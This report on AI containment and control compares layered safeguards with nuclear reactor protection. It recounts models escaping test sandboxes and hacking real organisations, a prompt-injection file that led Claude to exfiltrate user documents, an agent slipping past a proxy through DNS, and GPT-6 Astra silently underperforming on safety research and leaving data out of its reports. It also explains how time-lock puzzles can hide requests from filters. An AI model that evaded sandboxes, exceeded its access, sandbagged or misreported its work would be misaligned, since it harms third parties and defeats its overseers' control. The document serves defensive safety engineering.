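Preckshot did not trust an operating system to keep two programs apart, but gave more weight to the two programs' differences if the system was simple enough to treat as a small set of subroutines. The kernels under ordinary containers are far more complex than that. A serious kernel flaw could release an agent from its container and also expose any filter or counter running on the same machine.

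In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their sandboxes through a shared server during tests of their hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models exploited flaws in the server, which supplied software packages to the sandboxes and had its own internet access. They reached the internet through it and exchanged messages with models in other sandboxes, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. More sandboxes of the same kind would not have helped, because they would all have used the same server. In its technical report, OpenAI concluded that each security goal needs several overlapping, independent controls.

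### One mistaken setting

A barrier with flawless code can still fail if someone sets it up incorrectly. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed three cases in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic disclosed a fourth on 9 September. It also searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

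All four incidents happened in exercises that asked a model to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The same outside partner built all the test environments. Anthropic intended them to have no internet connection, but they had one, and at first neither company knew. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed.

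Anthropic had switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking so that it could measure what the models could do. That left the models' own training and the isolation of the test environment. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the environment's configuration.

The same mistake probably also weakened the models' training as a safeguard. Because Anthropic wrongly believed the environments were offline, it left the network open and told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access. This gave the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. A learned and a non-learned safeguard may therefore have failed for the same reason, just as a reactor's main system and its backup could both fail if their builders were given the same wrong pressure limit.

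The effect of the false statement is uncertain. Anthropic first suggested that the models had believed it, arguably with good reason, but later concluded that the models had been too quick to dismiss evidence against it. Researchers replayed parts of Mythos 5's run with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. Anthropic now asks testers to tell models not to use the internet, rather than that they have no access.

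Learned safeguards could have backed up the failed barrier. When Anthropic tested several of them on the first three incidents, the hacking classifiers used with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and the classifiers from Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked two. A monitor that reviews a model's written reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. An alarm triggered by any connection to an outside address does not depend on that reasoning, which is a practical advantage of using safeguards that rely on different signals.

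Configuration mistakes may be more common than flaws in the isolation itself. Anthropic checked recent tests run with its own sandbox tools and found no case in which a model had broken through the boundary to reach forbidden resources. It did find various configuration mistakes that models had used, though none led to a break-in outside the sandbox. If many sandboxes come from one template, a mistake in the template affects them all, as at Turkey Point.

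Anthropic now wants testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation. For part of this check, a program in the sandbox could simply try to contact an outside server, and the evaluation would start only if the attempt failed.

### Home-made parts

The network filter that failed at Anthropic, while the widely used components worked, was part of Cowork. It allowed connections to Anthropic's own servers because the product needs them. Claude followed hidden instructions in a file and sent a user's documents to an attacker's account on those servers. The filter had checked which service would receive the documents, but not whose account. Anthropic has since added a check that the request carries the credentials of the user's own session.

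The original filter worked as designed, but its rule was wrong, so building the same rule into hardware would not have prevented the leak. Anthropic now thinks of approving an address as giving permission to use every function available there.

This may be partly why home-made components fail more often. A network filter has to reflect what one product needs, so a company that buys a well-tested filter still has to decide which connections to allow. The evidence comes from three products and a handful of incidents. Established products can also fail, as another company's package server did at OpenAI.

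In the Cowork leak, a learned safeguard and a barrier failed together for different reasons. Claude obeyed the hidden instructions, and the filter allowed the destination. Two reactor systems with such different weaknesses would rarely fail together by chance, but someone attacking an AI system can look for a request that gets past both safeguards.

Anthropic put the new check inside Cowork's virtual machine because only software there can tell where a request came from. On Anthropic's servers, a request from Cowork looks like any other. This placement gives the check a better signal but makes it somewhat less independent, because it now shares an operating system with the code that the agent writes, which is the kind of arrangement Preckshot warned about.

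### Rules and code written by AI

If an AI model also writes the barriers that contain it, it becomes another possible shared cause of failure. *Anthropic's viral new work tool wrote itself* (Axios, 2026) quotes Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, as saying that "all" of Cowork was built with Claude Code. *The head of Claude Code hasn't 'written a line of code'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that by June, Cherny had not written any code by hand for eight months. Claude therefore wrote much of the product that contains it, though not the hypervisors underneath. Anthropic has not blamed AI-written code for the failure of the network filter, and a human programmer could easily have made the same mistake.

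*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) examines what can go wrong when related AI models write, defend and test software. It lists six things that two of these roles may share. These also apply to pairs of learned safeguards, and some apply to fixed barriers.

| What they share | Effect on two learned safeguards | Could a fixed barrier share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Both have similar ideas of what is normal, and the same poisoned data can affect both | Only if a model wrote its rules or code |
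| Model ancestry | Inputs that fool one are more likely to fool the other | Only if a model wrote its rules or code |
| Training procedure and vendor | Both have similar habits, and may favour output like their own | Only if a model wrote its rules or code |
| Tools and context | The same faulty setting or hidden instruction reaches both | Yes, through shared servers and settings |
| Method of checking | Both rely on learned judgement | No, because it follows a fixed rule |
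| What they check against | Both accept the same mistaken expectation | Yes, if the rule is based on the same mistake |

Changing vendors removes only the third of these dependencies and part of the second, because AI companies train on much of the same public material.

Ghanem cites two experiments from 2026 that measured how often AI-written programs fail together. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with 48 programs written by five coding agents using 23 models. Many of the programs failed on the same inputs, especially where the specification was difficult or ambiguous. Nogueira and colleagues tested programs from twelve models on 224 problems. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

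Both experiments compared programs with other programs rather than with classifiers, but the finding about ambiguous specifications is still relevant to barriers. Suppose the company's policy does not say whether a supplier's new bank account needs approval. If a model writes the payment rule and also labels the classifier's training examples, it may treat new accounts as acceptable in both. The payment rule would then contain the same mistake as the classifier, even though the rule is ordinary code.

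Ghanem is more optimistic about fixed tools that do not come from a model, such as program analysers and proof checkers. These tools do not share the model's blind spots for the kinds of fault they cover, and Ghanem concludes that "Coverage, not independence, is their weakness." That conclusion is less secure for a rule a model recently wrote. Related models might also fail together across writing, defending and testing software, but this is still a hypothesis because nobody has measured all three roles at once.

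A short written rule is at least easier to inspect than a trained classifier. The company could let an AI model write most of the payment program, but have an employee set the daily limit and approve each account. Someone else could then test the rule on cases the model didn't help choose.

### When isolation hides the agent

A non-learned barrier that works properly can still weaken a learned safeguard. Cowork's virtual machine, for example, kept out companies' security software, which often uses learned models to spot signs of an attack.

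Anthropic offers logs as a partial remedy, but they cannot fully replace live monitoring. If hidden instructions lead an agent to send data through a tool it is allowed to use, the log records only a successful, authorised request. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect what tools return before the agent reads it, even though this takes extra time.

To monitor a sealed environment live, a company has to create a route for data to leave. If the route works in both directions, a compromised agent might use it to attack the monitor. A one-way link would prevent that, but the monitor would then need a separate connection to stop the agent.

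## Threats that a fixed rule cannot represent

A barrier that runs on its own hardware, shares nothing with the learned safeguard and contains no errors can still let a harmful action through if everything it measures is normal. The inflated bill from the genuine supplier was one example. Stating the argument precisely shows which threats can get through this way and what would have to change for a barrier to catch them.

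### Same observations, same decision

Let O(x) stand for everything a barrier observes in case x, including anything it has stored from earlier. A fixed rule R turns observations into a decision, so

if O(x) = O(y), then R(O(x)) = R(O(y))

If a harmful case x and a harmless case y give the rule the same input, the rule has to pass both or block both. A more complicated rule would not help, because it would still have the same input. Choosing at random would not help either, because a rule that blocks a random tenth of such cases will stop a tenth of the harmful ones and a tenth of the harmless ones.

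Suppose Harlow Paper delivers £4,900 worth of paper in May and bills the company for £4,900. In June it delivers £490 worth and, by mistake or on purpose, bills for £4,900 again. Both times the agent asks to pay the same permitted amount to the same approved account, so the payment tool, the sandbox and the daily limit receive the same information. A fixed rule that blocked the June payment would also block the May one. If one such bill in 500 is wrong (an invented number), the rule would hold up 499 correct payments for each wrong one. An employee could review them all, but would need information that the barriers lack, for example from phoning the warehouse.

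Harmful and harmless cases more often overlap than match exactly. Suppose 30% of wrong bills are for more than £4,000, but only 5% of honest ones are. A rule that holds every bill above £4,000 catches 30% of the wrong bills and delays 5% of the honest ones. In general, for any rule,

catch rate − false-alarm rate ≤ D

where D measures how differently the two groups are spread over the possible observations. It is 0 if they are spread identically and 1 if they never overlap. A burst pipe does not try to resemble normal operation, but a fraudster can push D towards 0 by keeping every false bill below £4,000.

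### What a run-time monitor can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out the limits of a large class of barriers. Each one follows a program step by step and stops it when the next step would break a policy. The class includes reference monitors, firewalls and most other protection built into operating systems and hardware. These monitors have no information about what the program will do later or what it might have done instead. It follows that they can enforce a policy only if it meets three conditions:

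- Each run of the program complies or fails on its own, whatever happens in other runs.
- Once a run has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can put it right.
- Any run that breaks the policy does so after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call a policy a safety property if it requires that some specified bad thing never happen. "Pay only approved accounts" is one example. Such a rule can also depend on the past. Schneider's example forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file, and enforcing it requires storing only whether the program has read a file yet. But whoever writes that rule has to identify every way of sending a message, and Schneider warned that some may be buried deep in the system.

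The policy "every genuine invoice eventually gets paid" fails the third condition because the agent could always pay an unpaid invoice later. Adding a 30-day deadline fixes that, but a monitor still could not enforce the policy, because stopping the agent would not keep the deadline from passing. The three conditions are therefore necessary but not sufficient for enforcement. Basin, Jugé and colleagues later accounted for this in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* by distinguishing actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

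Schneider gives a similar example from online shopping. Once a seller has taken a customer's money, a monitor can block any other action until the seller delivers, but it cannot make the seller deliver. Barriers of this kind are much better at preventing wrong actions than at ensuring right ones.

"Never pay an inflated bill" meets all three of Schneider's conditions, since a single payment violates it and other runs don't matter. But the monitor would have to tell from the payment request whether the bill is inflated, and the request does not contain that information. To be enforceable, a policy must meet Schneider's conditions and also not be ruled out by the same-observations argument.

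### Policies that compare several runs

In 1973, the computer scientist Butler Lampson described the "confinement problem" of running another party's program on private data without letting it leak the data to the program's owner. Even if the program is blocked from writing files or sending messages, it can hide a few bits of information in the amount of the bill that its owner must receive for its use. It can also leak data by varying the load it puts on the computer, which another program can measure.

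Someone who sees a bill for £12.37 cannot tell from the amount whether the 37 pence encode anything. The bill leaks information if different customer data would have produced a different amount, so detecting the leak requires knowing what the system would have charged with other data.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) develops a theory of policies that apply to the full set of runs a system can produce. In one example, a program can output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit on any run. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so it satisfies the policy that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret. A second program always outputs the secret, which breaks the policy. But every run of the second program is also a possible run of the first, so a monitor that judges runs one at a time cannot allow the first program and stop the second. A tester could expose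 the leak by running the second program with different secrets and comparing the outputs.

Some of these policies concern performance rather than secrecy. For example, a policy might require a service's average response time across all runs to be less than one second. One slow run does not violate this policy if enough others are fast.

When a monitor cannot enforce a policy exactly, it can sometimes enforce a stricter one. Schneider pointed out that monitors meant to stop information flow do this, so they may also block harmless runs. The tags in CaMeL can likewise block a legitimate payment because its amount came from an invoice.

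### Differences that a filter cannot find in time

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that two prompts to a language model can differ in a way that matters even though no practical filter can tell them apart, because finding the difference takes too much computation.

Their main proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which anyone can solve but only after a long calculation. The solver starts with a number r, squares it t times, and after each squaring keeps only the remainder on division by n. The answer is

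r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two secret prime numbers. For a toy example, take n = 7 × 11 = 77, r = 2 and t = 10. Ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. Someone who knows the two primes can skip most of this. They divide the exponent, 2¹⁰ = 1,024, by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, keep the remainder, 4, and calculate 2⁴ = 16. In a real puzzle, n has hundreds of digits and t is very large, so only the puzzle's maker has a quick way to the answer.

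An attacker can encrypt a harmful request using the answer to a puzzle as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request both look like random numbers. Text-generating programs use random numbers to choose between possible words, so the attacker can give one these numbers instead and get an ordinary-looking prompt. A model built for the purpose can recover the numbers from the words, solve the puzzle, decrypt the request and carry it out. A filter with much less computing time than the model cannot distinguish this prompt from an innocent one.

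The proof assumes that innocent prompts vary enough to hide a puzzle and that the model looks for one. Ball and colleagues have shown that there are models no fast prompt filter can protect, but not that the models people use today are among them. They accept that a model that looks for puzzles may be contrived, but argue that weaknesses in computer security have often looked artificial until someone exploited them, as in the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. In versions of the proof where the attacker and the model cooperate by using cryptographic keys, even much slower filters fail.

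Ball and colleagues also proved that for any model, there is a second model and a definition of harm such that no efficient output filter can distinguish the second model's harmful outputs from the first model's outputs. This holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. But they chose the definition of harm to make the proof work, so the result is weaker evidence about familiar harms such as fraud.

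These theorems apply to learned classifiers as well as to word lists, so they give no reason to prefer one to the other. They do give a reason to prefer narrow formats, such as a payment amount, which holds only about 19 bits, far too few for a secure puzzle.

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. That may be right for systems that rely entirely on recognising harmful text. A one-way link blocks data in one direction regardless of its content, so its guarantee would hold even if every prompt contained a hidden puzzle.

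### Ordinary words

Suppose the invoice agent writes to the clerk, "Harlow Paper will stop deliveries unless we pay by five o'clock." This is a useful warning if it is true, but manipulation if the agent made it up to rush the clerk into approving a payment. A word list could not distinguish the two cases, because the wording is the same. Checking with the supplier would expose an invented deadline, but an agent can also manipulate the clerk with true statements by leaving out inconvenient facts.

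Whether a use is acceptable sometimes depends on the user's situation. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a guard on a model that rewrites text. The guard may be unable to determine whether a user is improving their own English or disguising someone else's work, because the same edit can serve either purpose.

Harmful advice can look equally ordinary. Ball and colleagues imagine an AI system that writes a complex business plan for cutting costs, and part of the plan subtly recommends excluding clients with certain characteristics. For example, the plan might advise a company to drop customers who need home visits. That could be a sensible saving, or it could exclude mostly disabled people. A filter for offensive language would not flag the plan. The company could count the disabled customers it would lose only if it had the data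 and thought to check.

### Subtly flawed code

An agent writing a company's payment software could make it check suppliers against the approved list by name instead of by account number. The software would handle every honest invoice correctly, but it would also pay a fraudster who used an approved supplier's name. A sandbox cannot distinguish saving this program from saving a sound one.

Unlike advice, code can be tested before anyone relies on it. A single test with the right name and the wrong account would reveal the mistake. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that conventional tools can often check code, schedules and other designs, regardless of how the AI system produced them. If a program passes a sound check, the company can rely on it for whatever the check covers. Schneider's limits on monitors do not apply to tools that analyse a program before it runs, because these tools can examine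 all its possible runs.

Someone still has to think of each requirement that a tool verifies. A tool that verifies that the program never pays more than £5,000 would accept the version that checks only names. Bloomfield and Rushby add that a tool may not work for a novel design, just as some aerodynamic simulators might not work for a lopsided aircraft, and that there may be no reliable tool at all for real-world strategies.

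### Harmful tasks in innocent parts

A fraudster could split a scam among several AI services. One might tidy up a letter about a change of bank details, another might lay out a form for the new account number, and a third might list the companies that buy from Harlow Paper. None of these requests is suspicious on its own, but together they produce a convincing letter asking Harlow Paper's customers to pay the fraudster.

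A rule that keeps a record of earlier steps can connect them if they all pass through it, as a daily limit does by adding up payments. If the three requests go to different providers, no single barrier receives them all. Even a barrier that received all three could not determine from them whether Harlow Paper had really changed banks, because the requests would be the same either way.

Monitoring longer sequences of actions can still help. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's earlier tests had missed and that appeared when staff used a model trained for long tasks. OpenAI paused access and, among other changes, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action. This gives a safeguard more evidence than a single step does, but inferring the purpose of a long series of actions usually requires a learned monitor.

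### Work that falls short without a warning

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra sometimes did worse work on safety research without telling the user. The blogger thezvi quotes the report at length in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Researchers saw Astra add unnecessary preliminary steps, abandon working solutions, and report obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused. One project was stuck for days until the researchers switched to another model.

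OpenAI then built pairs of coding tasks to measure the effect. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, the code in each pair was technically identical and differed only in its names, comments and documentation, which presented the work either as safety research or as research on AI capabilities. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

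OpenAI recalculated the gap after leaving out more and more of the runs.

| Runs left out | Remaining gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Explicit refusals | 5 |
| Also runs whose written reasoning included a decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also runs whose reasoning expressed even brief ethical doubt | 0.75 |

The last row links the gap to ethical doubts, but leaving out runs in this way cannot prove that the doubts caused it. OpenAI found no evidence in the model's reasoning of a strategy to obstruct safety research, though it could not rule out motives that did not appear in the reasoning. It considers excessive caution the simplest explanation, which fits with the gap growing by half when Astra was instructed to be careful.

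The five kinds of barrier would have had nothing to block. A model that leaves a task half done uses permitted tools on permitted files, and if anything uses them less. In a case IT之家 described, a researcher asked for a data export that included a grading model's reasoning. Astra left the reasoning out and decided not to mention this in its summary. An export without the reasoning is still a valid file. Like Schneider's seller, the model failed to deliver something, and a monitor that stops bad steps cannot carry out a step the model omitted.

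Even with the marking scheme, a tester can tell little about a single run, because Astra also missed about 84% of the items under the capabilities framing. The problem, like a slow average response time, shows up only across many runs. If each item were an independent pass or fail, a tester would need roughly 490 items under each framing to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size at the usual 5% significance level. Items within one task are probably related, so more would be needed in practice.

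Learned safeguards did not do well here either. In most of the sessions where staff noticed the problem, Astra's reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour. In employees' everyday use, Astra's reasoning contained an explicit decision to withhold help silently in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests. thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying the true rate of underperformance on safety tasks might be higher.

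### Limiting a harm without recognising it

A barrier can sometimes limit a harm without recognising it. With a cap of £5,000 a day, a wrong payment of £4,900 will go through, but a second one on the same day will not. This is consistent with the same-observations argument because the running total has changed, so the barrier's inputs are different for the two requests.

A low cap causes little disruption if the company normally pays out £3,000 a day, but if it normally pays out £50,000, the cap has to be higher and the company could lose more.

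A delay can help in a similar way. If the company holds all payments above £1,000 for two days, it delays correct and incorrect bills alike, but the warehouse has time to report that most of the paper never arrived.

Neither method does much to prevent a harm that takes only one step, such as bad advice that a manager follows. Caps do not help against covert underperformance, where the agent does too little work. The company could set a minimum, say 200 lines of code a day, but an agent could meet it with padding.

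### Adding a signal

The same-observations argument applies only to a given barrier and its current inputs. Another input may let the barrier distinguish two cases that previously looked identical.

Anthropic repaired the leak from Cowork by checking each upload's credential as well as its destination. The hidden instructions came with an access key for the attacker's account, so this check could distinguish the attacker's upload from an ordinary one.

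| Upload | Destination | Credential | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the user's account | Anthropic's servers | Session token | Allow | Allow |
| To the attacker's account | Anthropic's servers | Attacker's key | Allow | Block |

The new rule is as simple as the old one and does not depend on recognising a malicious instruction. However, it cannot distinguish some other attacks from legitimate actions. For example, if hidden text made the agent upload the wrong document to the user's own account, the destination and the credential would both be correct.

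For the June bill, the company could use a three-way match, which compares the invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record. A bill for £4,900 would not match a delivery worth £490. Preckshot proposed the same remedy for Type 3 failures, where the usual sensors give misleading readings. The delivery record has to come from a separate source, such as the warehouse. If the agent fills it in from the supplier's paperwork, the same false figure could appear in both the invoice and the delivery record. The match would also fail if a dishonest employee placed a false order and signed for a false delivery.

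OpenAI's paired tasks are a new signal too. A developer could run such pairs before every release and hold back any model whose gap between the paired tasks exceeded a fixed threshold. This would check the model as a whole but would not stop any particular piece of poor work. Someone also has to suspect in advance which difference between tasks matters. OpenAI built its test after staff had complained, and a test that compared short tasks with long ones might have found no gap.

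### Fixed rules that rely on learned detectors

If no simple measurement separates the cases, the company could train a model to score each invoice from 0 to 1 for signs of fraud, and add a fixed rule that holds any payment scoring above 0.8. The rule would be ordinary code and might work perfectly, but it would still let the June bill through if the model gave it a score of 0.1. The combination is therefore a learned safeguard, like the permission system in Claude Code's automatic mode.

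Bloomfield and Rushby studied this problem in detail. They want designers to trust learned components as little as possible and to surround them with simpler, well-understood conventional guards, because testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates and nobody understands how learned components work well enough to provide the missing assurance.

A fixed rule can work well for a drone flown by AI. If the drone is safe anywhere inside a permitted block of airspace, a conventional navigation system can track its position and a conventional guidance system can take over at the boundary. This safeguard needs no machine learning, and its guarantee holds however badly the AI flies.

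Bloomfield and Rushby concede that such a guard is much harder to build for a self-driving car. They distinguish between a guard's rules about how the world works and its picture of what is currently around it. Engineers can write the rules for braking and steering by hand. But the guard also needs the locations of pedestrians, and finding them generally takes machine learning. If the guard uses the same picture as the main system, it will miss any pedestrian missing from that picture.

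In Arizona in 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then switched between "vehicle" and "other", and later between "bicycle" and "unknown". Because the label kept changing, the software never correctly predicted where she was heading. Even a flawless rule to brake for anything about to cross the car's path would have needed that prediction.

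The car could have a simpler guard that brakes for any nearby obstacle without identifying it. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that sudden braking is a crude response, that false alarms would trigger it often, and that it would help prevent only some kinds of accidents. When the American Automobile Association tested automatic emergency braking, it prevented some rear-end collisions but none of the crashes in which one car drove into the side of another at an intersection.

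They suggest combining the two approaches, much as many nuclear plants do with a limitation system that corrects drifting conditions early, so the shutdown system has to act less often. In a car, a second AI system with its own view of the road could make early, gentle corrections, so that the crude conventional brake rarely had to act. The strong guarantee would still come only from the brake, and only for the accidents that it can detect.

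Designers can also change the job so that a simple guard is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby's example is a driverless shuttle bus on its own isolated track, which doesn't need sophisticated perception. Similarly, the company could let the agent pay only fixed monthly bills, such as rent, and leave the rest to the clerk.

General-purpose agents are the hardest case. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) note that it is hard to specify what counts as correct for work such as correspondence or research. They expect that checking such work will often require more AI, although conventional software can check some of it. They want AI-based checkers to be diverse and demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor. Their 2024 report explains that diversity is hard to rely on because no feasible test can confirm that two systems fail independently,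 and some situations may be difficult enough to make both fail.

### Why physical limits are easier

Reactor protection avoids much of this difficulty because the danger is a physical quantity. Overheating damages fuel whether the cause is a stuck valve, a careless operator or an error by an AI system. A rule does not need to distinguish between two commands that would bring the reactor to the same dangerous state, because it should block both.

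*GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) presents a system from the American company MSBAI in which learned models propose actions and a fixed rules engine can veto them. One planned use is a very small reactor controlled by rotating drums that absorb neutrons on one side. The rules engine would reject any drum command if the predicted fuel temperature or reactivity, a measure of how fast the chain reaction is growing or dying away, exceeded its limit. A high score in other respects could not override the veto.

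The veto would act on predictions instead of measurements, which the pressure trip described earlier uses, so it could reject a command before the drums move. But if a prediction is wrong, two commands with the same predicted temperature could lead to different real ones, and the rule would give the same result for both. Grosvenor and colleagues therefore want to base safety on validated physics software rather than a learned model. A separate trip on the measured temperature could still catch some of the remaining errors.

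Several parts of the reactor version are still research goals. The best evidence for the rules engine comes from a different task, preparing the grids used to simulate airflow around aircraft. When MSBAI's researchers switched off the fixed constraints, a measure of how well the grids captured the layer of air next to the surface fell from 98% to 85%. Those constraints also apply to quantities that a program can calculate directly. A £4,900 payment has no comparable limit, because the same sum can be correct for one delivery and wrong for another.

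## What it means to trip an AI system

When a reactor trips, the control rods fall and the chain reaction stops. AI systems have no single equivalent. A safeguard on an agent that pays a company's invoices might refuse one payment, close the session or cut the agent off from the bank, and each of these has different consequences for the company. If the consequences are bad enough, tripping the safeguard may do more harm than not tripping it.

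### Where a trip should lead

A safe state is a condition in which a system can remain without causing serious harm for as long as it takes to find and repair a fault.

A trip alone does not put a reactor in a safe state. The falling rods stop the chain reaction, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps giving off heat. This decay heat is about 6.5% of full power just after shutdown, 1.5% an hour later and 0.4% after a day. A reactor the size of Sizewell B's produces about 3,400 megawatts of heat at full power, so an hour after a trip it would still produce about 50 megawatts. At Fukushima, the three operating reactors tripped correctly during the earthquake, but their fuel melted because the tsunami then knocked out the power for cooling.

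Reactors are fairly easy to trip safely. The NRC's 2010 study of diversity contrasts them with chemical plants. A nuclear plant has a de-energised safe shutdown condition, so cutting the power to the rods moves it towards that condition. A chemical plant may have no such condition, and stopping it can create a hazard. For example, a tank in which two chemicals react may need a stirrer to spread the heat towards the cooling pipes. If a trip cuts the power to the stirrer, the mixture can overheat. A backup for that tank has to stop the flow of chemicals but keep the stirrer powered.

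### Failing to trip and tripping needlessly

A protection system can fail to trip when there is danger, or trip when there is none. Designers often accept more of one error to reduce the other. In the invented example of four independent pressure channels, each channel missed high pressure one time in a hundred. If each also falsely reports high pressure one time in a hundred when the pressure is normal, the voting rule determines how often the whole system makes each error.

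| Channels needed for a trip | Chance of failing to trip | Chance of a needless trip |
|---|---|---|
| One of four | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 25 |
| Two of four | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Three of four | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 250,000 |
| Four of four | 1 in 25 | 1 in 100 million |

The usual two-of-four rule allows more needless trips than failures to trip. This makes sense for a reactor, where a needless trip interrupts electricity production but ends in the same safe state as a necessary one. In the chemical plant, a needless trip could cause an accident.

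The same reasoning gives a rough threshold for the invoice agent. If holding a good payment for a check costs £50 in staff time and making a bad one costs £4,900, the company should hold any payment whose chance p of being bad satisfies

p × 4,900 > (1 − p) × 50

which means any payment with more than about a 1% chance of being bad. If a needless trip instead stopped the whole accounts department for a day, the threshold would be much higher.

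### A chat, a database and a cold store

A chat session is the AI deployment most like a reactor. If a filter stops the model, no more text appears, and the program can wait indefinitely. The main danger is that a reply breaks off in the wrong place. For example, it might tell the user to take two tablets every four hours but stop before giving the daily maximum. The developer can avoid this by checking the whole reply before showing any of it, but the user then has to wait longer.

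An agent halfway through changing a database is more like the chemical plant. Suppose the invoice agent marks an invoice as paid and then asks the bank to send the money. If a barrier halts the agent between the two steps, the supplier gets nothing, but the company's records show the invoice as paid. If the agent does the steps in the opposite order, the same halt leaves a paid invoice marked as open, and the next session may pay it again.

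Databases have a partial solution called a transaction, a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. If the agent stops partway through one, the database cancels the unfinished changes. But it cannot cancel a payment that the bank has already made. To avoid paying twice, the company can give each payment a unique reference and arrange for the bank to ignore repeats, so that a restarted agent can safely send the request again. The company has to set up both the transactions and the references before the trip.

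Staff also need a reliable record of what the halted agent had done. OpenAI's guidelines from September 2026 recommend keeping agents' transcripts tamper-proof, for instance in storage that accepts each record only once, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The transcripts are meant for investigating incidents, but they would also help the clerk work out which invoices to check.

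A system that runs a continuous service may have no safe way to stop. If an AI system controls the refrigeration in a warehouse of frozen food, switching everything off will spoil the stock, and leaving the valves where they are may spoil it too. The safe state has to include a replacement controller, such as an ordinary thermostat, much as conventional guidance takes over from the AI in Bloomfield and Rushby's drone.

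OpenAI expects models to soon do most security work, including defending against other models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If that happens, a company that halts every model at once would also stop the ones defending it. It could exempt those models, but one of them might be the model that is misbehaving.

### From one refused action to a whole model

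Operators can trip an AI system at several levels.

| Halt | What it stops | What may continue | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse one action | A single payment, message or command | The agent, which can try another route | Allow the action later |
| End the session | The agent's current task | Programs it has started and notes it has saved | Start again, perhaps with some work lost |
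| Revoke credentials | Anything that needs the agent's keys | Work that needs no keys | Issue new keys |
| Halt a whole model | Every session that uses the model | Other models and programs already running | Restart the model |

An operator can reverse any of these halts, though people may have lost time or money in the meantime. The harm that prompted the halt is often permanent. Nobody can recall a published text once others have copied it, or a customer list once a stranger has it. Only the refusal of a single action reliably comes before the harm, because the check happens before the action. Permission systems and network rules work this way, which gives them an advantage over a monitor that reads what an agent has already done.

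An agent can try something else after a refusal, as a model in training at OpenAI did on 20 September 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. The agent was supposed to find obscure information without internet access. When its searches failed, it tried to contact a public chatbot, but a proxy blocked the request. The agent kept probing and got through using DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, which OpenAI had not filtered properly. It tested the connection with a simple question about France, then sent 18 more requests for help with its task.

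Ending a session may not remove the cause of the problem. Anthropic warns that a growing share of what agents read, such as memory files and shared folders, carries over from one session to the next. If the invoice agent has saved the fraudster's hidden instruction as a note, it will read that note the next time it starts.

Revoking credentials can undo part of a leak. If an agent sends a thief the password to a company's cloud account, cancelling the password makes the thief's copy useless, provided the thief has not used it yet. The company can revoke narrow credentials, like the session tokens in Cowork, without locking out its staff.

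Halting a whole model, as OpenAI did with its model for long tasks, is the most disruptive option, but it is sometimes the only adequate one. Every copy has the same weights, so a dangerous tendency in one is probably present in all.

### OpenAI's Control Room

In November 2026, OpenAI announced a central system for halting work on its research computers. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes it as covering every research job that draws output from a model, including training, evaluation and data processing. The procedure has four steps, which ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) sets out in more detail:

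1. A new job registers with Control Room and receives an ID.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends this ID to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine asks Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If a person or a monitoring system has stopped the job, Control Room denies permission and the engine refuses the request.

OpenAI put the check in the inference engines because researchers write the code for their own jobs and change it often. The engines have far fewer versions, and all requests pass through them. This design is close to Anderson's reference monitor, and it prevents a badly written job from disabling its own stop. OpenAI also continually searches its infrastructure for models running outside the system, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*.

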